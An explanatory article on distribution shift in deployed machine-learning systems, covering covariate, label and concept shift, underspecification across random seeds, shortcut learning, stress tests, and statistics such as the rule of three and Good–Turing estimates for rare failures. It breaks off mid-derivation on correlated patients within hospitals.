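# Distribution Shift in Deployed AI Systems and How to Design for Graceful Failure

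## What is distribution shift, and what forms does it take?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. For example, a camera company might write pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and then want to sell it for use on other makes, or a consultancy might sell intrusion-detection software that learned from four-year-old network traffic. Both examples come from Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. The editors thought that probably every real-world data analysis suffers from the problem. The loss of accuracy is sometimes slight, but a model can also fail badly after an excellent test score, because the score measures accuracy only on data like the test set.

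### Fitting and testing a model

In supervised learning, a developer starts with examples. Each pairs an input x, such as a photograph or a loan application, with its label y, the correct answer, such as "cat" or "repaid". The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong answer, and training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the average penalty over the examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk. The developer cares about the true risk, which is the average penalty over the whole population of cases, but can't compute it without having all the cases.

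Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that for empirical risk to be a fair substitute for true risk, the training examples must be independent draws from the same probability distribution that will produce the future cases. Under that condition, empirical risk converges on true risk as examples accumulate.

A flexible model can reduce its training loss by memorising examples, so developers hold some back and score the finished model on those. This held-out score is a good estimate of performance only on new cases from the same source. If a developer splits one hospital's scans at random into a training set and a test set, both sets come from the same scanners and the same local population, so the score is evidence about that hospital only. Researchers use "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) for the assumption that all cases,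 including future ones, are drawn independently from the same distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call it the "closed-world assumption". The online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its section *Environment and Distribution Shift*, gives the example of a cat door with a vision system that is trained on pictures of cats and dogs and never updated after a customer installs it. The system depends on whatever approaches the door over the following years resembling those pictures.

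### Three ways for a joint distribution to change

Inputs and labels together follow a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

P(x, y) = P(y|x) P(x) = P(x|y) P(y)

P(x) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(y|x), which most classifiers estimate, is the probability of each answer given the input. P(y) is how common each answer is, and P(x|y) describes what the inputs within one class look like. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) in deployment differs from P(x, y) in training. The standard types differ in which factor changes and which stays the same.

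In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same (a covariate is an input variable). Storkey imagines a model that uses a person's recent smoking habits to predict whether they will develop lung cancer within five years. A public smoking ban changes how much people smoke, but not the risk for a person with any given habits. A model that had captured P(y|x) exactly would still give the right probabilities, although its accuracy could drop if more of the new cases were close calls. Real models only approximate P(y|x), and they do so best where they had plenty of training examples. A straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve may be close over that stretch but far off beyond it, and covariate shift can move cases into the region where the fit is poor.

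Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, during an epidemic a larger share of a clinic's patients have the disease, but the disease causes the same symptoms as before. Many statisticians call this prior probability shift.

Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), which means the right answer for the same input changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives two examples. Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so a translation system that learned one region's usage will choose the wrong word in another. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over the years, so the same symptoms can lead to a different diagnosis. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students know, calls concept shift perhaps the hardest of the three forms to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a supervised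 model tries to estimate. Some of the old training examples are now false, whereas under covariate shift they are still true but unrepresentative.

The natural way to split the joint distribution depends on the direction of cause and effect. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes problems in which the inputs cause the label (a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud) from problems in which the label causes the inputs (a disease produces symptoms). It restricts covariate shift to the first kind and label shift to the second. The restriction makes sense because a cause can become more or less common without its effects changing. A ban that reduces smoking does not alter what smoking does to the lungs, and an epidemic does not alter what the disease does to a patient. But the epidemic does alter what a doctor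 should conclude from a cough, so label shift usually changes P(y|x) as well.

No method can cope with distribution shift without some assumption about what has stayed the same. In the textbook's example, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat from tomorrow, while the pictures stay exactly as they were. A system that sees only the pictures cannot detect the change.

### One screening test at two prevalences

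A worked case of label shift shows how much can go wrong while the model stays the same. Take a screening test with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 90 of every 100 people who have the disease, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it clears 95 of every 100 who do not. These two figures describe P(x|y), with the test result as x. The developers measured them in a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease. A health service now offers the test to the general population, where 1% do. For 10,000 people in each setting:

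| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 67% | 15% |
| Share of all results that are correct | 94.5% | 95.0% |

Roughly one alarm in seven is correct in the general population, compared with two in three in the clinic. A doctor who learned in the clinic to trust an alarm will now send mostly healthy people for further tests. Overall accuracy has meanwhile gone up a little, because the test classifies healthy people correctly more often than sick people and they now make up a larger share of those tested. Anyone who watched accuracy alone would conclude that the test was working better than before.

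If the new prevalence p is known, the repair is easily made by putting p into Bayes' rule, as Storkey points out for label shift in general. The share of alarms that are true is then 0.90p / (0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)). If p is unknown, it can be estimated from the alarm rate. The test raises alarms for a share 0.05 + 0.85p of the people tested, so an alarm rate of 5.85% implies a prevalence of 1%. The textbook section gives the same method for any number of classes.

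All of this depends on P(x|y) staying the same. If worn equipment raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the same calculation returns a prevalence of about 2.2%, more than double the true value. People in a specialist clinic may also have more advanced disease than those found by mass screening. If so, sensitivity also drops in screening, and the example is no longer pure label shift.

### Changes that fit the types badly

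Mixtures of this kind remain a problem for the taxonomy. Moreno-Torres and colleagues noted that P(x) and P(y|x) can change together but set the case aside, partly because it was rarer and partly because they considered it impossible to solve at the time. Later researchers have been more willing to study combined shifts. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) cites the criticism that pure covariate shift and pure label shift are too restrictive for common tasks, and analyses a combined form that arises when one follows the other.

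A deployed model may also encounter classes that were absent from its training data. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs and is shown a fox, so every answer available to it is wrong. They call this concept shift, or "semantic shift", whereas *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, treats new classes as covariate shift. The same text defines label shift as a change in P(y) with P(x) unchanged. The screening test would not meet this definition, because its alarms fell from 1,350 to 585 per 10,000 people, which means P(x) changed too. Since papers use these names differently, the formula is a more reliable guide when comparing them.

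Distribution shift can also occur when a population is made up of groups whose proportions change. Storkey calls this "source component shift" and suspects it may be the most common form. For example, traffic on a university's network varies over the year because different groups of students come and go. If the data do not record who belongs to which group, every factor in the two splits above can change at once, even when each group behaves exactly as it always has. If a model serves one group badly, its average performance will depend on how many of that group are present.

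A deployed model can also cause the shift itself. In the textbook's example, a lender's model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, everyone applies in Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict repayment. The new data can also appear to confirm the model. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes a lender that charges higher interest to people its model rates as likely to default, which makes them more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (2020) formalized these effects and lists traffic forecasts, crime prediction and recommendations among the cases. The usual response is to retrain on recent data, but the retrained model changes people's behaviour again. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the result as a loop of fitting and shifting. Research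 in this area aims for a model that does well on the distribution it brings about.

### Where real inputs depart from training data

Equipment is an obvious source of distribution shift. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras, sensor mountings that loosen and vibrate, and a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. They also list rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated. Moving to a new site can change many things at once. A satellite image classifier trained on one region in one season may encounter both different terrain and different foliage. Users' habits and interests also change. An advertising model trained before a new device appeared has no data on interest in it, and a shop's recommender that did well all winter may keep suggesting Santa hats long after Christmas.

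A high test score makes differences between populations harder to see. The textbook's writers once advised a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, none of which would help a doctor tell whether a sixty-year-old was ill. The writers judged that conventional methods were unlikely to correct the problem, and the company lost a significant sum of money.

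Some distribution shift arises before training, when people clean or select the data. Someone may discard illegible samples from a set of handwritten characters, which leaves too few of the characters that are most often illegible. Sensors may fail most often in extreme conditions, so the most extreme readings are missing. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so the data for its next model leave out those it turned down. Developers also create shift on purpose when they discard common cases to balance the data with a rare class. That shift is the easiest to undo because they know its size.

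These shifts are natural, meaning that nobody designed the inputs to make the model fail. Adversarial shift occurs when an attacker crafts inputs for that purpose, such as when a spammer rewords a message to get past a filter. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) separates the two on the grounds that natural shift leads to silent failures and adversarial shift leads to targeted exploitation.

### From covariate shift to graceful failure

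*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) introduced the term "covariate shift". It addressed a problem in sample surveys and designed experiments, where the inputs that researchers observe often follow a different distribution from those of the whole population. Shimodaira weighted each observation by the ratio of its density in the population to its density in the sample, a technique now known as importance weighting. With a large sample, the weights help when the model is too simple to express the true relation, but unweighted fitting is best when the model is correct.

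The 2009 collection gathered scattered work under the name "dataset shift". Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues still found authors using several terms for the same idea, or using one term in several senses. Usage has since become somewhat more consistent. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same three types to today's large general-purpose models.

Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made distribution shift part of AI safety. They considered a model that is trained on one distribution and used on another, usually with few or no labels to measure its performance there. They wanted the model to often perform well on the new distribution and to detect when it was performing badly, so that it could act cautiously or ask a person. They also objected to methods that assume covariate shift, because nobody can test that assumption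 without labels. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the paper, asked whether systems could be robust to changed data "or at least fail gracefully".

A silent failure is an error that neither the system nor its users notice at the time. Amodei and colleagues found that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings made mistakes on noisy ones, often with high confidence, so users had no reason to check the output. A failure is graceful when a person or a system notices it, the harm is limited and recovery is possible. Service is reduced in steps instead of stopping all at once. For example, a telephone system fails gracefully if it detects the noise, asks the caller to repeat the request and then passes the call to a human operator, even if its recogniser is no more accurate than those that fail silently.

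## Why can two models with the same test score behave differently in use?

A held-out test score is an average over cases like those in the training data. Two models can reach the same average and still give different answers on other inputs, such as scans from a new make of camera. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this is a key reason why models fail in deployment. A problem is underspecified if several solutions satisfy it equally well, as with the equation x + y = 10. A program that has to return one solution will return whichever one its starting point leads to, and training a neural network is often like this.

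### A set of near-equal models

A machine-learning pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a finished model. D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models whose average loss on the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable for the chosen type of model. Developers usually check the finished model only on held-out data from the same distribution, so nothing in the procedure favours the models that will also work elsewhere. Which model the pipeline returns then depends on details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting parameters and the order of the training examples.

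Some researchers call this set of models with similar accuracy a "Rashomon set", and call the disagreement between their individual predictions "predictive multiplicity" (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026, *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*). This disagreement can matter even without distribution shift, since two equally accurate models may give the same loan applicant different answers.

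A structural failure occurs when the model with the best possible test score has to use a misleading feature. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous, and may have based that judgment on information that was not in the photograph. A model that ignored the ink would therefore have scored worse on the test. In use, the model is supposed to help the doctor reach a judgment, so there is no ink yet. Any model that fits such data well should have this defect, and retraining with a new seed would not remove it. In an underspecified pipeline, by contrast, F* may contain a model that works well in deployment, but the developer can't identify it by its test score.

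### Three epidemics with the same early growth

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with the SIR model, a standard tool for forecasting epidemics. It divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The transmission rate is β, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = βI(S/N) − I/D

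The first term is the rate of new infections and the second is the rate of recoveries. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dI/dt = (β − 1/D)I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine that difference but not β or D separately.

| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth, β − 1/D | R0 = βD | Peak share infected at once |
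|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.3 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.3% |
| 0.15 | 20 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 30% |

In all three rows, infections double about every seven days, so 10 infected people become about 200 after a month. A forecaster with only that month's counts has no reason to prefer one row over another. But in a city of a million people, about 15,000 would be infected at once at the peak in the first row, and 300,000 in the last.

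The peak can be worked out by dividing the equation for I by the one for S, which is dS/dt = −βI(S/N). This removes time. If s and i are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, and R0 = βD is the number of people whom one case infects at the start, then di/ds = −1 + 1/(R0·s). Integrating from s = 1 and i = 0 gives i = 1 − s + (ln s)/R0. Infections stop growing when s = 1/R0, so

peak share infected = 1 − (1 + ln R0)/R0

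For R0 = 1.5 this is 1 − 1.405/1.5, or about 6%. For R0 = 3 it is 1 − 2.099/3, or about 30%.

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on their initial guess for D. Two fits that matched the data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The simulated data came from the SIR equations themselves, so errors in the equations did not cause the difference. Another kind of information helps. If doctors find that patients stay infectious for five days, then D = 5 and β must be 0.3. Epidemiologists who advise governments use such outside data, on the course of infection in patients and on how often people meet.

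### The experiments of 2020

D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same effect in much larger models, including some designed for hospitals. They ran each pipeline many times, changing only the seed or another small detail, and confirmed that the resulting models had nearly equal test scores. Then they compared the models under changed conditions.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. The copies classified an average of 75.9% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so copies one standard deviation above and below the average scored about 22% and 17%. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on corrupted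 ones. The variation between copies depended on the type of change, and when the researchers altered the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

Models with similar average scores can also disagree about individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 typically gave different answers on 16% of the ImageNet test photographs and on 51% of those in ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Some increase is expected, because models that make more errors have more chances to differ. A larger classifier pretrained on far more images did better on both sets, but pairs of its copies still disagreed on 25% of ObjectNet images, compared with 6% of ImageNet images.

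For medical images, the team fine-tuned pretrained models, which means training them further on a particular task. Ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting values for fine-tuning. The team tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Their AUC, a measure of how reliably a model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones, varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. The new-camera set had only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had nearly identical calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual disease rates, on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that refers patients above a fixed probability could therefore refer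 different people depending on the model's random starting values.

Underspecification also affects models much simpler than neural networks. A genetic risk score is usually a weighted sum of a person's genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that one can replace another with almost no effect on accuracy, even if only one of them causes the trait. The team built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice among the correlated variants. All predicted about equally well for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, but their performance varied far more for non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was 0.135 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation), so choosing the score that did best on British data would have been only slightly better for non-British participants than choosing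 at random.

Part of any spread between runs is luck, because a test set is a finite sample. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated this luck from real differences in quality. Jordan trained a small image classifier 60,000 times and split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so picking a seed by its test score achieved almost nothing. Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. After removing sampling noise, the estimated spread was 0.034 points on ImageNet and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. Removing the noise strengthens the case for underspecification, because it shows that the copies were practically equal on familiar data but that some really were better than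 others on shifted data, for reasons Jordan could not explain.

### Shortcuts and simple features

Models in F* often use different features. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails under other conditions. For example, a model may identify cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach.

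They demonstrate the idea with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Such pictures can be classified correctly in at least three ways, by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three rules score perfectly on a test set with the same arrangement. A simple network trained on the pictures learned the location rule, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. The surgical ink was also a shortcut, but it improved the test score. The location rule is a case of underspecification because it scored the same as the intended rule.

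The way networks are trained helps explain why they so often learn the easier rule. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This loss pushes on the model's output score in proportion to 1 − p. Once an easy feature has raised p from 0.5 to 0.99, the push has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01, which leaves little to drive the learning of a second, harder feature. Geirhos and colleagues also note that this loss encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

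Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strong the effect can be. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary with fewer straight pieces could separate the classes. In one experiment, they built images that paired a handwritten zero with a photograph of a car, or a one with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. When they swapped the digits at random between images after training, the networks did no better than chance. Swapping the vehicles had no effect, because the networks had learned nothing useful about cars and trucks. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was noisy and more complex features would have predicted the answer better.

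Shah and colleagues also found that the networks stayed highly confident when the complex features contradicted the simple one. A network that ignores the vehicle won't become less confident when the vehicle is wrong. This is one way silent failures arise. However, the datasets were built to separate simple features from complex ones, and the researchers only conjecture that the effect is as extreme in ordinary data.

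A more recent theory, from *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026), describes the preference for simple rules as a form of data compression. It adds the bits needed to state a rule to the bits needed to state the answers once the rule is known. A more complex rule is worthwhile only if it saves more bits on the answers than it takes to state. Suppose a shortcut is right 90% of the time. Correcting its errors takes about 0.47 bits per example, so with enough examples a longer but perfect rule needs fewer bits overall. If the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, the longer rule saves nothing, and adding more data of the same kind will not change that. The variety of the data can matter more than the amount. According to *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025), a mathematical study of transformers (the architecture behind most language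 models), a rule based on position can reach 100% training accuracy and still fail on new sequences, while sufficiently diverse training data lead the model to a general rule.

If training always settled on the simplest feature, every seed would produce much the same model. This is roughly what happened in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, where combining several networks could fail to help because they shared the same weakness. D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed could matter a great deal. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 models had similar test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. Across the models, the correlation between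 the gap in these ratings and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some models relied on the stereotype as a shortcut much less than others, with little or no loss of accuracy. A plausible explanation for both findings is that all runs learn the same feature when one is far easier than the rest, but small random differences determine which feature a run learns when several are about equally easy.

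Agreement between models trained with different random seeds is weak evidence that they are sound. In *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned RETFound, a pretrained model for retinal images, to detect glaucoma. With each of three seeds, AUC on one dataset was about 0.83 for all eyes but about 0.70 when the researchers compared only people of similar age. Comparing the seeds alone would not have revealed the role of age. The drop does not prove that the model used a shortcut, since glaucoma becomes more common with age and the drop may partly reflect real biology. On a second dataset, matching by age made almost no difference.

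### Are large pretrained models still underspecified?

Larger models trained on more data than those of 2020 might depend less on the random seed, and their average scores do look stable. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard question sets was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs with sudden jumps in the training loss. Individual answers were less consistent. By the end of training, agreement between pairs of models was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. At 3 billion parameters, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average task scores of 54.0 to 54.5 across three seeds, while results on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points.

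Larger models trained with different random seeds seem to agree more than smaller ones do, but not equally on all words. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that such models gave to the next word or word fragment. The larger models grew more alike late in training, but the smallest did not. Agreement was much better for common words. For rare words, the models ended further apart than they had been before training, when they all gave nearly equal probability to everything. An average score gives little weight to rare words, so it would barely reflect this difference.

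Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested more directly whether similar pretraining leads to similar behaviour on new kinds of input. They pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without supplying coordinates. The final losses were within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to work out the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The median model was 89% accurate on new questions of this kind, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among the 15 that did best on the mixed questions.

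The difference came from how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal representation of a good one, their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training a poor model to imitate the good model's outputs left it at about 7%. So two models can agree on most outputs and still differ in what they can learn next. The cities are an artificial problem, but copying a good internal representation also helped in real language models of 160 million and 410 million parameters.

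Chance affects the fine-tuning of larger models too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds. Results varied more between seeds than with any change they tried to the data or training recipe. The share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. All three models reasoned in Greek at similar length, so only some behaviours depended on the seed. Safety can also vary with the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning always made the tested models more harmful, but in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed.

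This evidence suggests that making models larger can reduce underspecification but does not remove it. The evidence comes from models far smaller than today's leading systems, which cost too much to pretrain dozens of times for comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team's ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but those checkpoints are not public.

Test scores can also mislead developers who are choosing between types of model. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, compared a network trained from scratch with an adapted pretrained model at outlining polyps in colonoscopy images. On familiar sources, the overlap with the correct outline, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.880 for the network trained from scratch and 0.878 for the pretrained model. On one outside collection, the scores were 0.632 and 0.698. The pretrained model was better there on average, but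 across all the polyp test sets it missed the polyp completely in 13 images, which the other network never did. Complete misses give a doctor no warning at all, even though a poor outline may still draw attention to the right area.

### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test checks a model's behaviour under a named change of conditions. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds.

A stratified test scores a model separately on different groups within an ordinary test set. The team did this by skin type for ten skin-condition classifiers from the same pipeline that differed only in their random seeds. For one of the darker skin types, with 798 images, accuracy varied between models more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), so some models would have looked less fair than others. The team treated these comparisons as exploratory, and the variation in another group could well have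 been noise.

A shifted test measures average performance on a changed distribution, such as pixelated photographs or images from a new camera. The team also ran a shifted test on 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. Staff usually take routine blood samples in the morning and extra ones at other times from patients who need closer monitoring. The time of a blood test therefore helps predict risk, but this link depends on how the hospital works and could change. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not needed for the diagnosis, performance fell and the models' scores spread further apart.

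A contrastive test, such as the one with the sentences about doctors, changes a single input in a way that should not affect the answer and compares the outputs before and after. When this test was applied to individual records, two kidney models with different seeds changed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times. An average over all patients would have hidden this difference.

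Passing one stress test is weak evidence that a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models for a reasoning task and found that scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly correlated, so someone has to decide which changes matter for the intended use. A result also applies only to the trained model that was tested, so if a developer retrains with the same code and data but a new seed, the new model needs its own tests.

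Stress tests can also help developers choose a better model from F*, and this need not reduce ordinary accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained a kidney model without the time of day as an input, and it did just as well on the standard test.

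## Why do small or narrow training sets hide future failures?

Developers can stress-test a system only for conditions they have thought of, and they usually need examples of those conditions. A dataset may lack such examples because it is small and misses rare cases by chance, or because it is narrow, with every example coming from the same few hospitals, cities or decades. More data from the same source fixes only the first problem. A million more photographs taken on sunny days will include more of the rare things that happen on sunny days, but no snow. A test set from the same collection will also lack snow, so it can't show whether the system fails in it.

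### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If a given p makes a clean run very unlikely, then a clean run is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than p. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. So 300 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about 1%, at that confidence level. A system that fails in 1% of cases would complete 300 trials without a failure about 5% of the time.

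*Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. Traffic in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher. Test driving can therefore reveal far more about common failures than about the worst ones.

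The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to RAND's figure of 275 million. That figure assumes nobody dies, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. About 89% of Waymo's miles were in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area and Phoenix, whereas the human fatality rate covers every kind of American road and weather. Even a perfect record in those cities would be weak evidence about driving in a Minnesota winter.

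### How often will a new kind of case turn up?

The rule of three bounds the rate of failure, whatever the causes. A developer may also want to know how often a system will encounter kinds of situations that are absent from its data. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed a way to estimate this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose kind i turns up with probability pᵢ at each encounter. It is absent from the first n encounters with probability (1 − pᵢ)^n. Adding up over all kinds, the expected chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is

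Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

We don't know the pᵢ, but we can easily count the kinds seen exactly once. The expected value of this count is Σ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1). Divided by n, this is almost the same as the sum above, with an exponent of n − 1 instead of n. The Good–Turing estimate is therefore the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n. We can also see this informally by removing a random encounter from the log and pretending that it comes next. It would be new only if its kind appeared exactly once in the log.

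If a log of 10,000 encounters contains 40 kinds that appear exactly once, the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen kind is about 0.4%. At that rate, a fleet with a million encounters a day would have about 4,000 encounters of kinds not in the log. The estimate depends on how finely people sort encounters into kinds. For example, a cyclist with an umbrella may or may not count as a different kind from other cyclists.

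The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate account for small sample size, but both assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. A log of summer driving can therefore be used to estimate surprises only in more summer driving.

### Heavy tails

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks rare events on the road may have a heavy tail, meaning that many kinds of event, each very unlikely, together make up a large share of the risk. In a talk, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds where a car has one dangerous surprise every million miles and only the number of kinds of surprise differs. The rows below on kinds of surprise seen once follow from the same numbers.

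| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per occurrence of each kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion test miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen in testing | All 100, about 10 times each | About 1% of them |
| Kinds seen exactly once | Almost none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | With luck, none are left | 1.01 million |

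In the heavy-tailed world, a billion miles of testing and about a thousand successful repairs make the car 1% better. A developer who keeps a good log can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell the two worlds apart. In this one, 990 of the 1,000 surprises happened only once, so about 99% of future surprises will also be new. The developer can therefore see that the repairs barely improve the car, even though each one works.

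Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could defeat a simple "drive/fail/fix" approach to development. How heavy the tail is on real roads remains uncertain, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on the slide. But there are reasons to suspect that it is heavy. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* points out that a dangerous case can consist entirely of familiar things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. If a construction worker is holding up a stop sign on a loose pole, the car must wait until the worker turns it round. A training set can have plenty of people, poles and stop signs without including a worker holding a sign. Twenty yes-or-no features of a scene allow more than a million combinations, although most won't matter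 for driving.

The same essay compares severe crashes to lottery prizes. The odds of winning the Powerball grand prize are 1 in 292 million, so a sample of a million tickets has only about a 1 in 292 chance of containing a grand prize winner. An estimate of the average payout based on that sample would almost certainly leave out the largest prize. Koopman doubts that companies can ever collect every dangerous case, and thinks the useful question is whether they can catch enough of them to make the remaining risk acceptable.

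### When 10,000 patients are worth 196

Treating patients at one hospital as independent examples is a strong assumption, because they share scanners, staff, local diseases and record-keeping habits. If a model is wrong about one of them, it is somewhat more likely to be wrong about others there. We can therefore learn less about other hospitals from that hospital's dataset than its size suggests.

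Suppose researchers test a model on m patients at each of k hospitals and record whether it was right about each patient. Let σ² be the variance of these results and ρ the correlation between two patients at the same hospital. If all patients were independent, the variance of the average result would be σ²/(km). With correlation, each patient's result also varies together with those of the other m − 1 patients at the hospital, and the variance becomes

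(σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

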